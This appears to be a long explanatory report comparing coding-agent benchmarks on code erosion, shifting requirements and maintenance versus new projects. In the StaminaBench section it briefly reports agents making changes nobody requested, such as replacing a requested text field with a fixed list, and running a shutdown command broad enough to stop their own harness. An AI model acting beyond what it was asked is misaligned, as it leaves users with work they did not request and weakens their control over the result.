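The benchmark's three scores help show where failures come from. Under the strict score, a program must pass every test for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones. The isolated score ignores tests from earlier checkpoints. The core score counts only tests of behaviour that the specification explicitly states or shows. GPT-5.5's scores divide its 196 checkpoints as follows.

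| Result at the checkpoint | Checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Passed all old and new tests | 29 |
| Passed all new tests but failed an old one | 26 |
| Passed the new core tests but failed other new ones | 76 |
| Failed a new core test or produced nothing | 65 |

In 141 of the 167 failures, the program failed at least one test of the newest requirements. In the other 26, it failed only tests of older requirements. Without the isolated score, the agent would appear to have failed the new work at those 26 checkpoints too.

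The scores don't completely separate inherited errors from new ones. A program can fail an old test because it never met the requirement, or because the latest change broke something that used to work. An inherited error can also make new tests fail. If the code searcher crashes on files it can't read instead of skipping them, it might fail only old tests. But if it numbers columns from 0 instead of 1, it will also fail almost every new test, because every search result includes a column number.

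Scores fell as the programs grew. Averaged over the models, the core pass rate dropped from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. The isolated rate fell from about 26% to about 7%, judging by its reported ratio to the core rate. The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times.

These trends could come from the inherited code, the requirements, or both. Searching code by structure is harder than searching for text, no matter who wrote the existing program. A larger program also takes more work to read, even if it is perfectly organized. Orlanski and colleagues didn't have agents attempt the later checkpoints from a clean version of the code, so it is unclear from their results how much of the decline the agents caused.

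### How the code changed

Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Verbosity grew mostly because of duplication. The duplicated share of the code nearly doubled, while the density of flagged patterns rose only 0.3%.

One program by Claude Opus 4.7, a command-line tool for allocating resources, shows how this happens. At the first checkpoint, its main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, which increased its mass about 18 times. The agent had replaced the library's option parser with its own loop. Users can put either a space or an equals sign between an option and its value, and the agent wrote separate code for both forms of each of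 the seven options instead of using a shared helper.

Different models write different kinds of slop. In a blog post on an earlier version of the benchmark, lead author Gabriel Orlanski says Claude Opus 4.6 copies and pastes code, while GPT-5.3 Codex adds too many layers of abstraction. Both models produced oversized functions.

### Comparison with 473 human projects

To find out whether this is normal for software, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 public Python projects. They sampled up to 30 commits from each project's history, 13,667 in total.

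| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Erosion added per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Verbosity added per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The difference in average erosion is large, and popularity, roughly measured by GitHub stars, doesn't seem to explain it. Projects with fewer than 100 stars averaged 0.33, about the same as the most popular ones. The verbosity figures are less fair to agents, because the researchers wrote some of the verbosity rules after seeing wasteful patterns in agents' code. Human programmers probably have bad habits that the rules don't cover.

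The difference in speed is hard to interpret, because a "step" means different things for the two groups. For agents, it is a checkpoint, which usually adds a substantial feature. For the comparison projects, it is the gap between neighbouring commits in a sample drawn from the project's whole history, which may be a one-line correction or years of work. Erosion per feature, or per thousand lines added, would be a better comparison.

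The human projects are also a selected group. Developers published and kept maintaining them, even the hobby projects, while many badly structured programs probably never reach that point. Agents also built different kinds of programs, mainly command-line tools and small web services, which need a lot of branching to handle options and requests. The human group includes scientific libraries and web frameworks. The agents' prompt told them to solve the specification completely and added, "That is all you need to do." Human developers who expect to maintain a project for years have more reason to tidy it. The fairest comparison would be with people building the same 36 programs under the same instructions.

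High verbosity isn't always a mistake either. Transformers, a popular library of AI models, scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it has a separate implementation for each family of models. This causes a lot of duplication but lets developers change one family without affecting the others.

The projects' recent history may include some agent-written code. Among 321 projects with enough commits before and after January 2024, 59% became more eroded. The typical increase in erosion was 0.014, about half of what agents added in a single checkpoint.

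### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for better code. The "anti-slop" prompt listed things to avoid, such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and unnecessary checks. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan before coding, write a simple solution and then refactor it (improve its structure without changing what the program does). The erosion and verbosity values in this table are averages over all checkpoints.

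| Model | Prompt | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
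| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the first checkpoint, but the code generally still got worse, by an average of 1.3 points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt had better code at the last checkpoint than at the first.

The prompts may have failed to stop the decline partly because of how they were worded. An agent starting from an empty folder can follow "no oversized functions" by writing small ones. At a later checkpoint, following it may mean taking apart working code, which could break it. The anti-slop prompt even discouraged this by instructing the agent, from the second checkpoint onwards, to focus only on adding the new features. The plan-first prompt did include refactoring, but as the last step of a session devoted to other work. Nobody tested a separate session just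 for improving the code's structure, so the results don't show that decline is inevitable.

Starting with better code still helps. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion was 28 points lower. At 1.3 points per checkpoint, the code would take more than 20 checkpoints to lose an advantage of that size, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight.

However, cleaner code didn't make the programs more correct. GPT-5.5 solved 29 checkpoints with the plain prompt, 18 with the anti-slop prompt and 16 with the plan-first prompt. The extra instructions may have distracted it from the specification. Some of the difference may also be due to chance.

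### Newer models

Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, publishes a ranking called *SlopCode Bench*. By late November 2026, it listed several newer models, which scored barely higher than earlier ones.

| Model | Effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
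| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| GLM 5.3 | Extra high | 12.2% | 24.0% | 0.56 | 0.32 | $1.86 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by three checkpoints out of 196, which could easily be chance. The ranking doesn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and it doesn't show whether any of the newer models solved a whole problem.

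This contrasts sharply with GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect record on Zero2Repo, perhaps because SlopCodeBench leaves the agent to infer some edge cases. If some hidden tests depend on details that a reasonable programmer wouldn't guess, even better models will keep failing them. The researchers checked the tests against the specifications, but they haven't published results from human programmers, which would show how high a score is realistic.

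Verbosity has fallen more clearly than failure rates. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity score of 0.16 is below the human average of 0.19, although its erosion is well above the human average. Higher effort reduced erosion in both models that appear twice in the table. Claude Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50, but the model cost about four times as much to run and solved three fewer checkpoints.

### Whether erosion causes later failures

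In SlopCodeBench, erosion at one checkpoint hardly predicted failure at the next, although programmers have long assumed that tangled code makes the next change more likely to fail. Erosion's correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate was −0.02, and its correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was a weak 0.17. Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 for pass rate and 0.50 for cost.

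These correlations combine easy and hard problems, so they could hide a real effect. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), Trivedi and Schmitt controlled for difficulty by comparing the same tasks across two versions of six existing projects. They used agents to make a cleaner or messier copy of each project that behaved the same way, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 33 tasks ten times in each version.

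The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the cleaner code and 92.1% in the messier code, so the mess didn't make it fail more often. It did work more efficiently in the cleaner code, using 7% to 8% fewer tokens and going back to files it had already edited 34% less often. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness, so the company had no obvious interest in finding that clean code left the success rate unchanged. But with over 90% of tests passing, these tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Each task was also a single change, so small faults had no chance to accumulate.

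Inherited errors have a much clearer effect. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents make three successive changes to existing projects. The agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from their own earlier work and once from the human developers' version. They completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when starting from their own work. When the program also had to pass all the earlier tests, they succeeded 19.6% of the time from their own work and 33.6% from the developers' version.

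In about two thirds of cases, the agents' own code already failed some of the earlier tests before they began the new task. These faults were hidden from the agents, who almost never repaired them and sometimes spread them. In one project, an agent wrote a function that split text into lines but lost the characters marking the end of each line. In the next task, it found this function and reused the same method, so the new feature failed too. The same agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code.

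The disadvantage disappeared when the agents' own code passed all the earlier tests. Agents starting from that code succeeded in 56.6% of cases, compared with 54.3% when starting from the developers' code, a difference well within chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents hinder later work mainly by leaving errors unrepaired, not by making the code harder to change. However, the code's structure had little opportunity to decay, because the developers' typical change was only 17 lines long and agents built on at most two of their own earlier changes.

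Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did find that agent-written code was harder for agents to work with, even when it passed the existing tests. They removed the contents of some functions from existing projects and had agents write them again. An agent then attempted the same follow-up task with each version. It did worse with the agent-written version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points.

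Complexity doesn't seem to be the reason, though. Among the tasks that an agent could solve in only one of the two versions, the complexity and length of the rewritten functions didn't help predict which version would fail, but changes in how a function checked its input or handled errors did. For example, a rewritten function might return an empty value where the original reported an error. The existing tests didn't detect the change, but a later feature could depend on the original behaviour. These differences explained only a small part of the results, and Patel and colleagues couldn't identify the cause of most failures.

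The experiments support prioritising the search for hidden errors over tidying code, at least if agents will do the later work. They are weaker evidence for code that people will work on, because people may find a 240-line function much harder to follow than an agent does. The experiments also all start from human-written projects, where most of the structure is already sound. A more direct test for new projects would be to take an agent's program halfway through a SlopCodeBench problem, make a second version with better structure and the same behaviour, and have agents finish both.

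## Requirements that are unclear or arrive during the work

In SlopCodeBench, agents' code got worse as requirements accumulated, even though the requirements arrived in writing and between sessions, and never contradicted earlier ones. Real users are less orderly, and the clinic's owner could cause four different problems for an agent.

- Missing detail: the owner never says how long an appointment lasts.
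- Ambiguous statement: the owner writes that clients can cancel "up to a day before". For an appointment at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the deadline could be 3 p.m. on Monday or the end of Monday.
- Requirement revealed late: three hours into the build, the owner mentions a back-pain class on Thursdays that takes eight clients at once.
- Replaced requirement: the owner asks for payment at the time of booking, then decides that clients will pay at the desk. The agent now has to remove something as well as add something.

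A careful agent can find a missing detail by looking for gaps in the request. Ambiguity is harder to notice, because the first reading usually seems complete. When the owner replaces a requirement, both versions stay in the conversation, and the agent has to work out which one applies.

### How a guess spreads through a program

The owner's original request mentions "appointments with our three therapists", so the agent assumes that each slot takes one client. It creates a database table with one row per slot and a column for the client's name. The booking function rejects any slot that already has a name. The staff page shows one name per slot, the reminder program looks up one email address, and the cancel button clears the name. The agent also writes a test to check that a second booking for the same slot fails.

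When the owner mentions the Thursday class, all of this has to change. The program needs a separate table of bookings, so that eight bookings can refer to the same slot, and the agent has to move the existing bookings into it. If the agent overlooks the cancel function, one client who drops out may cancel the class for everyone. The old test now fails when the program behaves correctly, so an agent that trusts its tests might put the restriction back. The agent could instead avoid the redesign by creating eight slots for the same time, but every later feature would then have to treat them as one class.

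The length of an appointment could be just as important to the owner, but if the agent stores it as a single setting, changing it takes a minute. The work needed to fix a wrong guess depends mostly on how many other parts of the program rely on it. A planner can at least write down some of these guesses before the coding starts.

### Sixty requests instead of one specification

In *When the Specification Emerges*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured how much worse a program turns out when its design becomes clear only gradually. They call this loss SLUMP, short for "faithfulness loss under emergent specification".

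The tasks come from 20 recent machine-learning papers, each presenting a method that an agent can implement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 divided the methods into 371 components for a grader to check. For each paper, it also invented a history in which a researcher starts from a vague idea and gradually arrives at the published method. It then turned each history into about 60 coding requests. Claude Code and Codex each built every method twice, once from the series of requests and once from a single prompt containing the whole paper, which made 80 runs.

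A judge model searched the finished code for each component and scored it from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful to the paper). Two people who independently scored a sample of 120 gave the same score as the judge 92% and 87% of the time. The researchers also measured reuse, the share of the functions and classes in standalone modules that the rest of the program actually used. The overall score gives both measures equal weight:

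overall score = ½ × (component score ÷ 4) + ½ × reuse

| Agent | Source of the design | Component score | Reuse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Whole paper | 3.03 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Claude Code | Series of requests | 2.72 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Codex | Whole paper | 3.25 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Codex | Series of requests | 3.24 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

Starting with the whole paper gave a better overall score on 16 of the 20 papers with Claude Code and 14 with Codex. Codex implemented the individual components equally well either way, so nearly all of its loss came from lower reuse. Lower reuse also accounted for about two thirds of Claude Code's loss.

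One of the papers describes a neural network for modelling large molecules. By the fortieth turn, it was clear from the requests that each layer should update three things, including the atoms' coordinates. The agent wrote a module that did this, but when it later assembled the full model, it replaced the module with new code that didn't update the coordinates. The same agent kept all three updates when it had the paper from the start. The agents' own tests did little to reveal such losses, because the tests' pass rates were almost unrelated to the overall score.

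However, some of the measured loss may not be a fault. The invented histories include changes of mind, such as replacing a module with a better one. If the old module stays in the folder, reuse falls even though the final program is correct.

The two conditions differ in information as well as timing. The requests stated only about two thirds of the components explicitly, and the agent had to infer most of the others. An agent with the paper could look them up. So part of the loss may come from wrong guesses rather than from losing track of earlier requests. Putting all 60 requests into a single prompt would separate the two causes.

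Yan and colleagues also tested a remedy called ProjectGuard, which keeps two records outside the agent's context window: the design decisions the user has settled on, and a list of the program's files and functions taken directly from the code. Before each request, a model uses these records to brief the agent on which decisions apply and which modules to reuse. When the context window is nearly full, ProjectGuard can start a fresh session with both records.

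With ProjectGuard, Claude Code's average component score rose from 2.72 to 3.00, which recovered 90% of the loss on that measure. The number of components with full marks rose from 118 to 181, and the number absent or wrong fell from 72 to 49. The benefit was uneven across papers, with scores improving on 13 of the 20 and a median per-paper recovery of only 35%. Codex had almost no loss of this kind to recover, but its reuse improved on 15 of the 19 papers with usable figures.

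### A hundred change requests

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also gives agents their requirements over a long session, but the requirements are clear. The agent builds a server from scratch to store records such as users and orders, then receives up to 100 change requests. Each request combines five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new type of record. A program generates the hidden tests, and the written instructions contain everything needed to pass them. The session ends when the agent fails a turn and has no retries left.

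Researchers at Amazon tested seven open-weight models in six harnesses on 20 such sessions. Without feedback, GLM-5 in the Mini-SWE harness did best, passing an average of 6.2 turns, including the initial build. Several models averaged less than one turn, so they often failed on the first version of the server.

An agent could get these results even if it handles most individual changes correctly. If its chance of passing is the same every turn, an average of 6.2 corresponds to a chance of about 86% per turn, or roughly 97% per change with five changes per turn.

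The most common mistake was making the rules for checking data too strict or too loose. For example, agents accepted empty values where the instructions prohibited them. Some agents also made changes that nobody had requested. One agent, told to add a text field for a type of activity, created a fixed list of allowed activities instead. Sobal and colleagues suggest that agents pay less attention to the instructions as the session grows, although most of these failures happened within the first few turns.

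Detailed error messages helped the models get much further. When GLM-5 in the OpenCode harness could retry each failed turn twice with detailed error messages, its average rose from 4.5 turns to 57. When it was told only that some test had failed, it averaged 10.7. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 39.4 turns with detailed messages and 2.8 without them. Few users could supply messages that precise after every change, because they would need a complete test suite for a program still in development.

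With more retries, agents fixed most of their coding mistakes, and harness problems ended more of the sessions. Some models tried to run tools during compaction, which made OpenCode stop with an error. Others tried to shut down their server with a command so broad that it also shut down the harness.

StaminaBench didn't test the strongest commercial models because of the cost, which the researchers estimated at about $22,700 for GPT-5.5 in one harness. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) later tested newer models on series of 20 requests in existing projects. In 56% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 20 requests without missing a requirement or breaking an earlier test. None of the other nine models did so in more than 51% of attempts.

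### Changes of mind and interruptions

In StaminaBench, new requirements constantly replace earlier ones, but the agent also has to modify its own code, so a failure could come from either difficulty. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the difficulty of following changing requirements by showing agents the whole conversation before they wrote any code. In one version of each task, the user stated the final requirements once. In four others, the user reached the same requirements differently, for instance by asking for something else first and then replacing it.

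One task involved a program that looks up stored passwords and keys. The final rule was that a missing required key must cause an error, while a missing optional key may return a default value. When the user first requested different behaviour and then explicitly replaced it with this rule, one agent still applied the old behaviour to required keys.

In 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed on at least one of the other four versions. Chance could explain much of this, so it isn't strong evidence that changes of mind confuse agents. If each of the other four attempts had an independent 10% chance of failing for any reason, 34% of cases would include at least one failure. Average success was almost identical, at 78.8% for the direct version and 78.7% for the others. The experiment covers only five tasks, so it can't rule out a larger effect on other tasks.

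Changes that arrive while the agent is working seem to cause more trouble. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) paused agents partway through tasks in existing projects and continued each run in two copies, one of which received a change. The changes included new requirements, edits by other people and altered tools. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged copies and 25% of the changed ones. Part of that drop reflects stricter grading, because the changed copies had additional checks, such as whether the agent had preserved a colleague's work. When the change was a newly revealed constraint, 13 of the 17 systems scored zero and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16%, though these scores generally require success in both copies.

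The researchers then gave five of the systems more help by announcing the change, letting the agent read the project's current state, and finally deleting the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the score by 6 to 9 points, and deleting the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the SLUMP results, where agents did worse when they lost track of earlier decisions, because an old conversation contains both decisions that still apply and decisions that don't. ProjectGuard revises its records when the user changes the design, so it can keep the current decisions without keeping the whole conversation.

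### How much answers help

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a study from the freelance marketplace Upwork and two universities, directly compares asking about missing requirements with guessing them. Its 100 tasks are based on real software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and some starting files. Another model, which had the full requirements, played the client and answered only what the agent asked. The researchers tested two inexpensive models as the agent and varied their access to the requirements. This table gives the share of tasks in which the finished program passed every test.

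| Access to the requirements | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 6% | 5% |
| Questions during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions before coding only | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements provided at the start | 75% | 71% |

Guessing almost always failed, but the guesses were probably better than the figures suggest. The hidden requirements included technical details, such as how to start the program and what format its output should have, and a human client might accept formats that a test would reject. GPT-5.6 Luna met 38% of the individual requirements without asking questions and 83% when it asked questions first.

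Asking during the work was much less effective than asking beforehand. Li and colleagues suggest that new answers kept changing the agents' earlier decisions, and that the agents confused old assumptions with current requirements. The agents also answered questions about the requirements less accurately after asking during the work, which fits this explanation.

Agents also stopped asking questions too soon. The nine models ended the conversation when the client had fully revealed, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, delivered a fully working program in only 67% of tasks. A quarter or more of the programs by the two cheaper models failed even when the models had all the requirements, so incomplete answers aren't the only problem.

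The instructions told agents to ask about important missing details, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would ask unprompted. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that models left to decide for themselves when to ask often fail to ask necessary questions. A model can instead write several programs from the same request and ask the user about any differences in their behaviour, but the same paper reports that this produces many unnecessary questions.

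### Simulated users

Using a model to play the client makes such experiments affordable, but the model may not behave like a real client. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them. The simulated client was given the full requirements, but its first draft was still wrong for about 300 of 4,418 replies.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) based the simulated users in *SWE-Together* on recordings of real ones. They collected 11,260 sessions in which developers had worked with coding agents, and turned 109 of them into tasks in existing projects. Replaying the original messages word for word wouldn't work, because a new agent does the work differently. For example, a complaint about a forgotten button makes no sense if the new agent has already added it.

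A language model received the original user's goals and the situations in which that user had spoken up. After each of the agent's turns, the model read a summary of the work and either stayed silent or sent a message, such as a correction or a new requirement.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the seven models, solved 63% of the tasks and needed an average of 1.38 corrections per task, with mild hints counting as a fifth of a correction. MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% and needed 2.17. Models that solved more tasks needed fewer corrections (correlation −0.92). In an unsupervised run, nobody would provide these corrections. The benchmark has no runs without a user, so it is unclear how many of the tasks depended on them.

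The simulated users were hard to tell from real ones. When four people compared pairs of sessions and tried to identify the real user, they chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the simulated users conveyed only about 72% of the original users' requests. The graders used a fixed list of goals based on the original session, so an agent could lose points for missing a goal that the simulated user never mentioned.

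These simulated users also can't interrupt an agent during its turn or look at the program on a screen. The task selection favours clear goals and measurable results, which excludes many of the vague requests that lead agents to guess the most. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a later system for replaying sessions, uses a simulated user that asks only for things the original user asked for, even if the new agent's work would have given a real person new ideas. Both systems rely on developers who chose to publish their sessions, and those developers may give better instructions than the clinic's owner.

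### Asking first, recording assumptions and stopping at checkpoints

For an overnight run, the value of a question depends on how long the answer takes. An agent saves time on average by asking if:

waiting time < chance of a wrong guess × time needed to correct it

Suppose the clinic's owner starts the run at 10 p.m. and goes to bed. At 11 p.m. the agent needs to determine whether a slot can ever take more than one client. If it stops to ask, it loses eight hours waiting for the owner to reply at 7 a.m. If its guess has a 30% chance of being wrong and a correction would take five hours, guessing loses 1.5 hours on average, so it should guess. But the owner could have answered in a minute at 10 p.m., so asking then would have been worthwhile even with a 1% chance of a wrong guess.

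This and the SWE-Clar results both favour asking as many questions as possible at the start. However, the owner can't anticipate everything, and the agent doesn't yet know which details will matter. The agent could use the owner's time better by asking mainly about guesses that would be hard to reverse, such as what counts as a booking, and choosing the button colours itself.

The calculation also holds only if somebody discovers the wrong guess. If the owner doesn't think to test the Thursday class, they may find out only when the second client can't book. Keeping a short list of the agent's assumptions, such as "each slot takes one client", and the parts of the program that depend on each one reduces this risk. The owner could check the list for mistakes, and an agent correcting one would know where to look.

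*Solver Agent* (2026) describes a theoretical physics system that must write down how it interprets a problem before it starts, and later steps refer back to the assumptions they use. According to the paper, the system can still make a choice without recognising it as one. This could easily happen with the clinic's slots, since the agent may assume one client per slot without ever considering the question. Listing assumptions also doesn't prevent the wasted hours.

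Checkpoints limit wasted work by having the agent stop for approval at fixed points, such as after it designs the database, but they need to come early. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) supplied missing information at different points in more than 6,000 runs on three benchmarks. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while information about the input data remained useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, clarification of any kind made the results worse than no clarification. In an eight-hour run, the owner would therefore have to approve the goal within the first 48 minutes.

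The owner's comments also need to be specific. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when they learned only that something was wrong, and between a quarter and a half when they learned which test had failed. So a comment like "The Thursday class has only one place" is likely to help more than "booking doesn't work".

An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for an answer. On a booking site, for example, it could ask the owner about group classes and then build the login page, which doesn't depend on the answer. This works until the only features left are ones that depend on the answer. That may happen soon, since the calendar, the reminders and the staff page all depend on how a booking is defined.

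## New projects compared with maintenance of existing code

The clinic's agent has to guess so often partly because it starts from an empty folder. If the booking site had been running for five years, the agent could learn from its code what counts as a booking. New projects should therefore be harder for agents than maintenance, and most published scores seem consistent with this. But the benchmarks that produced those scores also differ in other ways, and maintenance has its own difficulties.

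### The same models on both kinds of work

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026), a paper about training coding agents, lists scores for the same models on new and existing code. Agents write whole Python libraries from a description in NL2Repo-Bench and change existing projects in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | NL2Repo-Bench (new) | SWE-bench Pro (existing) | SWE-bench Verified (existing) |
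|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.3 | 79.2 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 64.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.9 | 67.7 | 85.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9 | 62.1 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.1 | 58.6 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4 | 54.2 | 80.6 |

All six models did worst on the new projects. GPT-5.6 Sol's score was 39 points lower on NL2Repo-Bench than on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Opus 5's was 21 points lower.

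Task size could explain much of this gap. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Milestone* that the average solution is 33 lines long in the original SWE-bench, 107 in SWE-bench Pro and over 3,000 in NL2Repo-Bench. An agent that writes a hundred times as much code has more chances to make a mistake, whether it starts from an empty project or existing code. The gap is also much smaller on SWE-bench Pro, at 4 points for Opus 5 and 8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

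The scoring rules have the opposite effect. NL2Repo-Bench normally reports the average share of tests passed, while SWE-bench gives no credit unless every relevant test passes. In NL2Repo-Bench's original results, agents fully rebuilt very few of the libraries, so its scores would be much lower under SWE-bench's rule.

Models may also have seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified, which draws on just 12 open-source Python projects whose fixes are public. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that, because of contamination and design problems, it no longer meaningfully measures coding ability. The libraries in NL2Repo-Bench are public too, but a model can probably memorize a short fix more easily than a whole library.

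SWE-bench Pro isn't a reliable substitute. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark after the audit found many broken tasks. Some tests reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so it's unclear whether the errors raise or lower the scores overall. *From Repositories to Training Environments* also gives no source for the closed models' scores, which may come from different harnesses.

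In the same paper, the researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on records of a larger model's work. Copies trained on six existing collections of maintenance tasks scored between 22.6 and 25.2 on NL2Repo-Bench, close to the original model's 23.8. A copy trained on building whole projects scored 46.4. It also improved on SWE-bench Verified, from 65.8 to 72.2.

This could mean that building a project requires skills that fixing bugs doesn't teach. But five of the six maintenance collections also lowered the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, so they may just have been poor training material for this model.

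### Both kinds of task in one benchmark

A fairer comparison would use the same scoring rule for new projects and maintenance. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with 20 tasks of four types: building from scratch, adding features, fixing bugs and restructuring code. It doesn't report scores by type, though, and with so few tasks the differences would mean little anyway.

The best agents passed 16.7% of their attempts. The researchers started with 958 university assignments and 50 real workflows and discarded the ones that Codex could already do, which partly explains the low scores.

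The benchmark shows how often agents cause regressions, which are faults that a change introduces in something that used to work. Nine pairs of model and harness attempted each task three times, for 540 runs. Based on the published percentages, agents met every new requirement in 83 runs but also caused a regression in 24 of those. DeepSeek-V3.1 caused the fewest regressions overall, probably because it accomplished little. Tasks that start from an empty folder have almost no code to break, so the regression rate on tasks with existing code may be higher than these averages.

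Feng and colleagues also gave agents a human-written plan without any code, and Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate rose from 16.7% to 58.3%. Without the plan, three attempts with test feedback gave 55% and took almost three times as long. A plan settles some of the same questions that an existing codebase would, so it might help most on new projects, but checking this would require results by task type.

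### Release-sized changes

Agents also do much worse on maintenance when the tasks are larger. In *SWE-EVO*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave agents the notes for a project's next release and had them make all the changes at once. The developers' own changes averaged 611 lines in 21 files. An agent had to pass every test of both the new and the old behaviour, an average of 874 tests.

GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but 22.9% of SWE-EVO's 48 tasks. Both benchmarks test maintenance of existing code, yet the 50-point gap between them is larger than any in the table above. Models may therefore score badly on new projects mainly because the projects are large, rather than because they are new.

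The hardest releases, which no agent completed, had an average of 14.8 linked pull requests (sets of changes that developers propose together), compared with 1.7 for the easiest group. If an agent had a 90% chance of getting each pull request right, it would complete about 84% of the easiest releases and 21% of the hardest.

Agents often misread the request when working on existing code too. A judge model attributed over 60% of GPT-5's failures to not following the release notes correctly, although no person checked its labels. An agent can learn how a program works now from its existing code, but not always what the next version should do.

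The harness also made a large difference to some models. In the full results, GLM-4.7 scored 39.6% in one harness and 4.2% in the other. The higher score exceeds the 25% given in the abstract as the best result. Both harnesses limited agents to about 100 steps, which is few for a change to 21 files.

### Building on earlier changes

*SWE-Milestone* tests agents on a series of changes to the same project. Deng and colleagues divided parts of the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 steps. Agents worked through each project's steps, building on their own earlier work. For comparison, they also attempted each step separately, starting from the developers' code.

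Scores were above 80% on the separate steps, but the best score for a whole series was Claude Opus 4.6's 38%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The steps were the same in both conditions, so these results are much better evidence about the effect of earlier work than a comparison of two benchmarks would be.

*Agentic Software* (2026), which uses the benchmark's earlier name, EvoClaw, presents these figures as success rates. They are actually scores that give partial credit:

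recall = new tests passed ÷ all new tests

precision = (new tests passed + 1) ÷ (new tests passed + old tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

An average step has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 100 old ones, only 1.6% of the total, its recall is 100%, its precision is 18 ÷ 118, or 15%, and its score is 26%. Under the stricter rule that every test must pass, no agent completed more than 13.4% of the steps, and most completed steps were early in a series.

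The score also appears to count the same fault more than once. If an agent breaks the search function in step 3 and never repairs it, the search tests keep failing in steps 4, 5 and 6. That is reasonable from a user's point of view, since search stays broken. But agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate while the damage to older ones accumulated, so the fall from 80% to 38% doesn't show that they became half as good at adding features.

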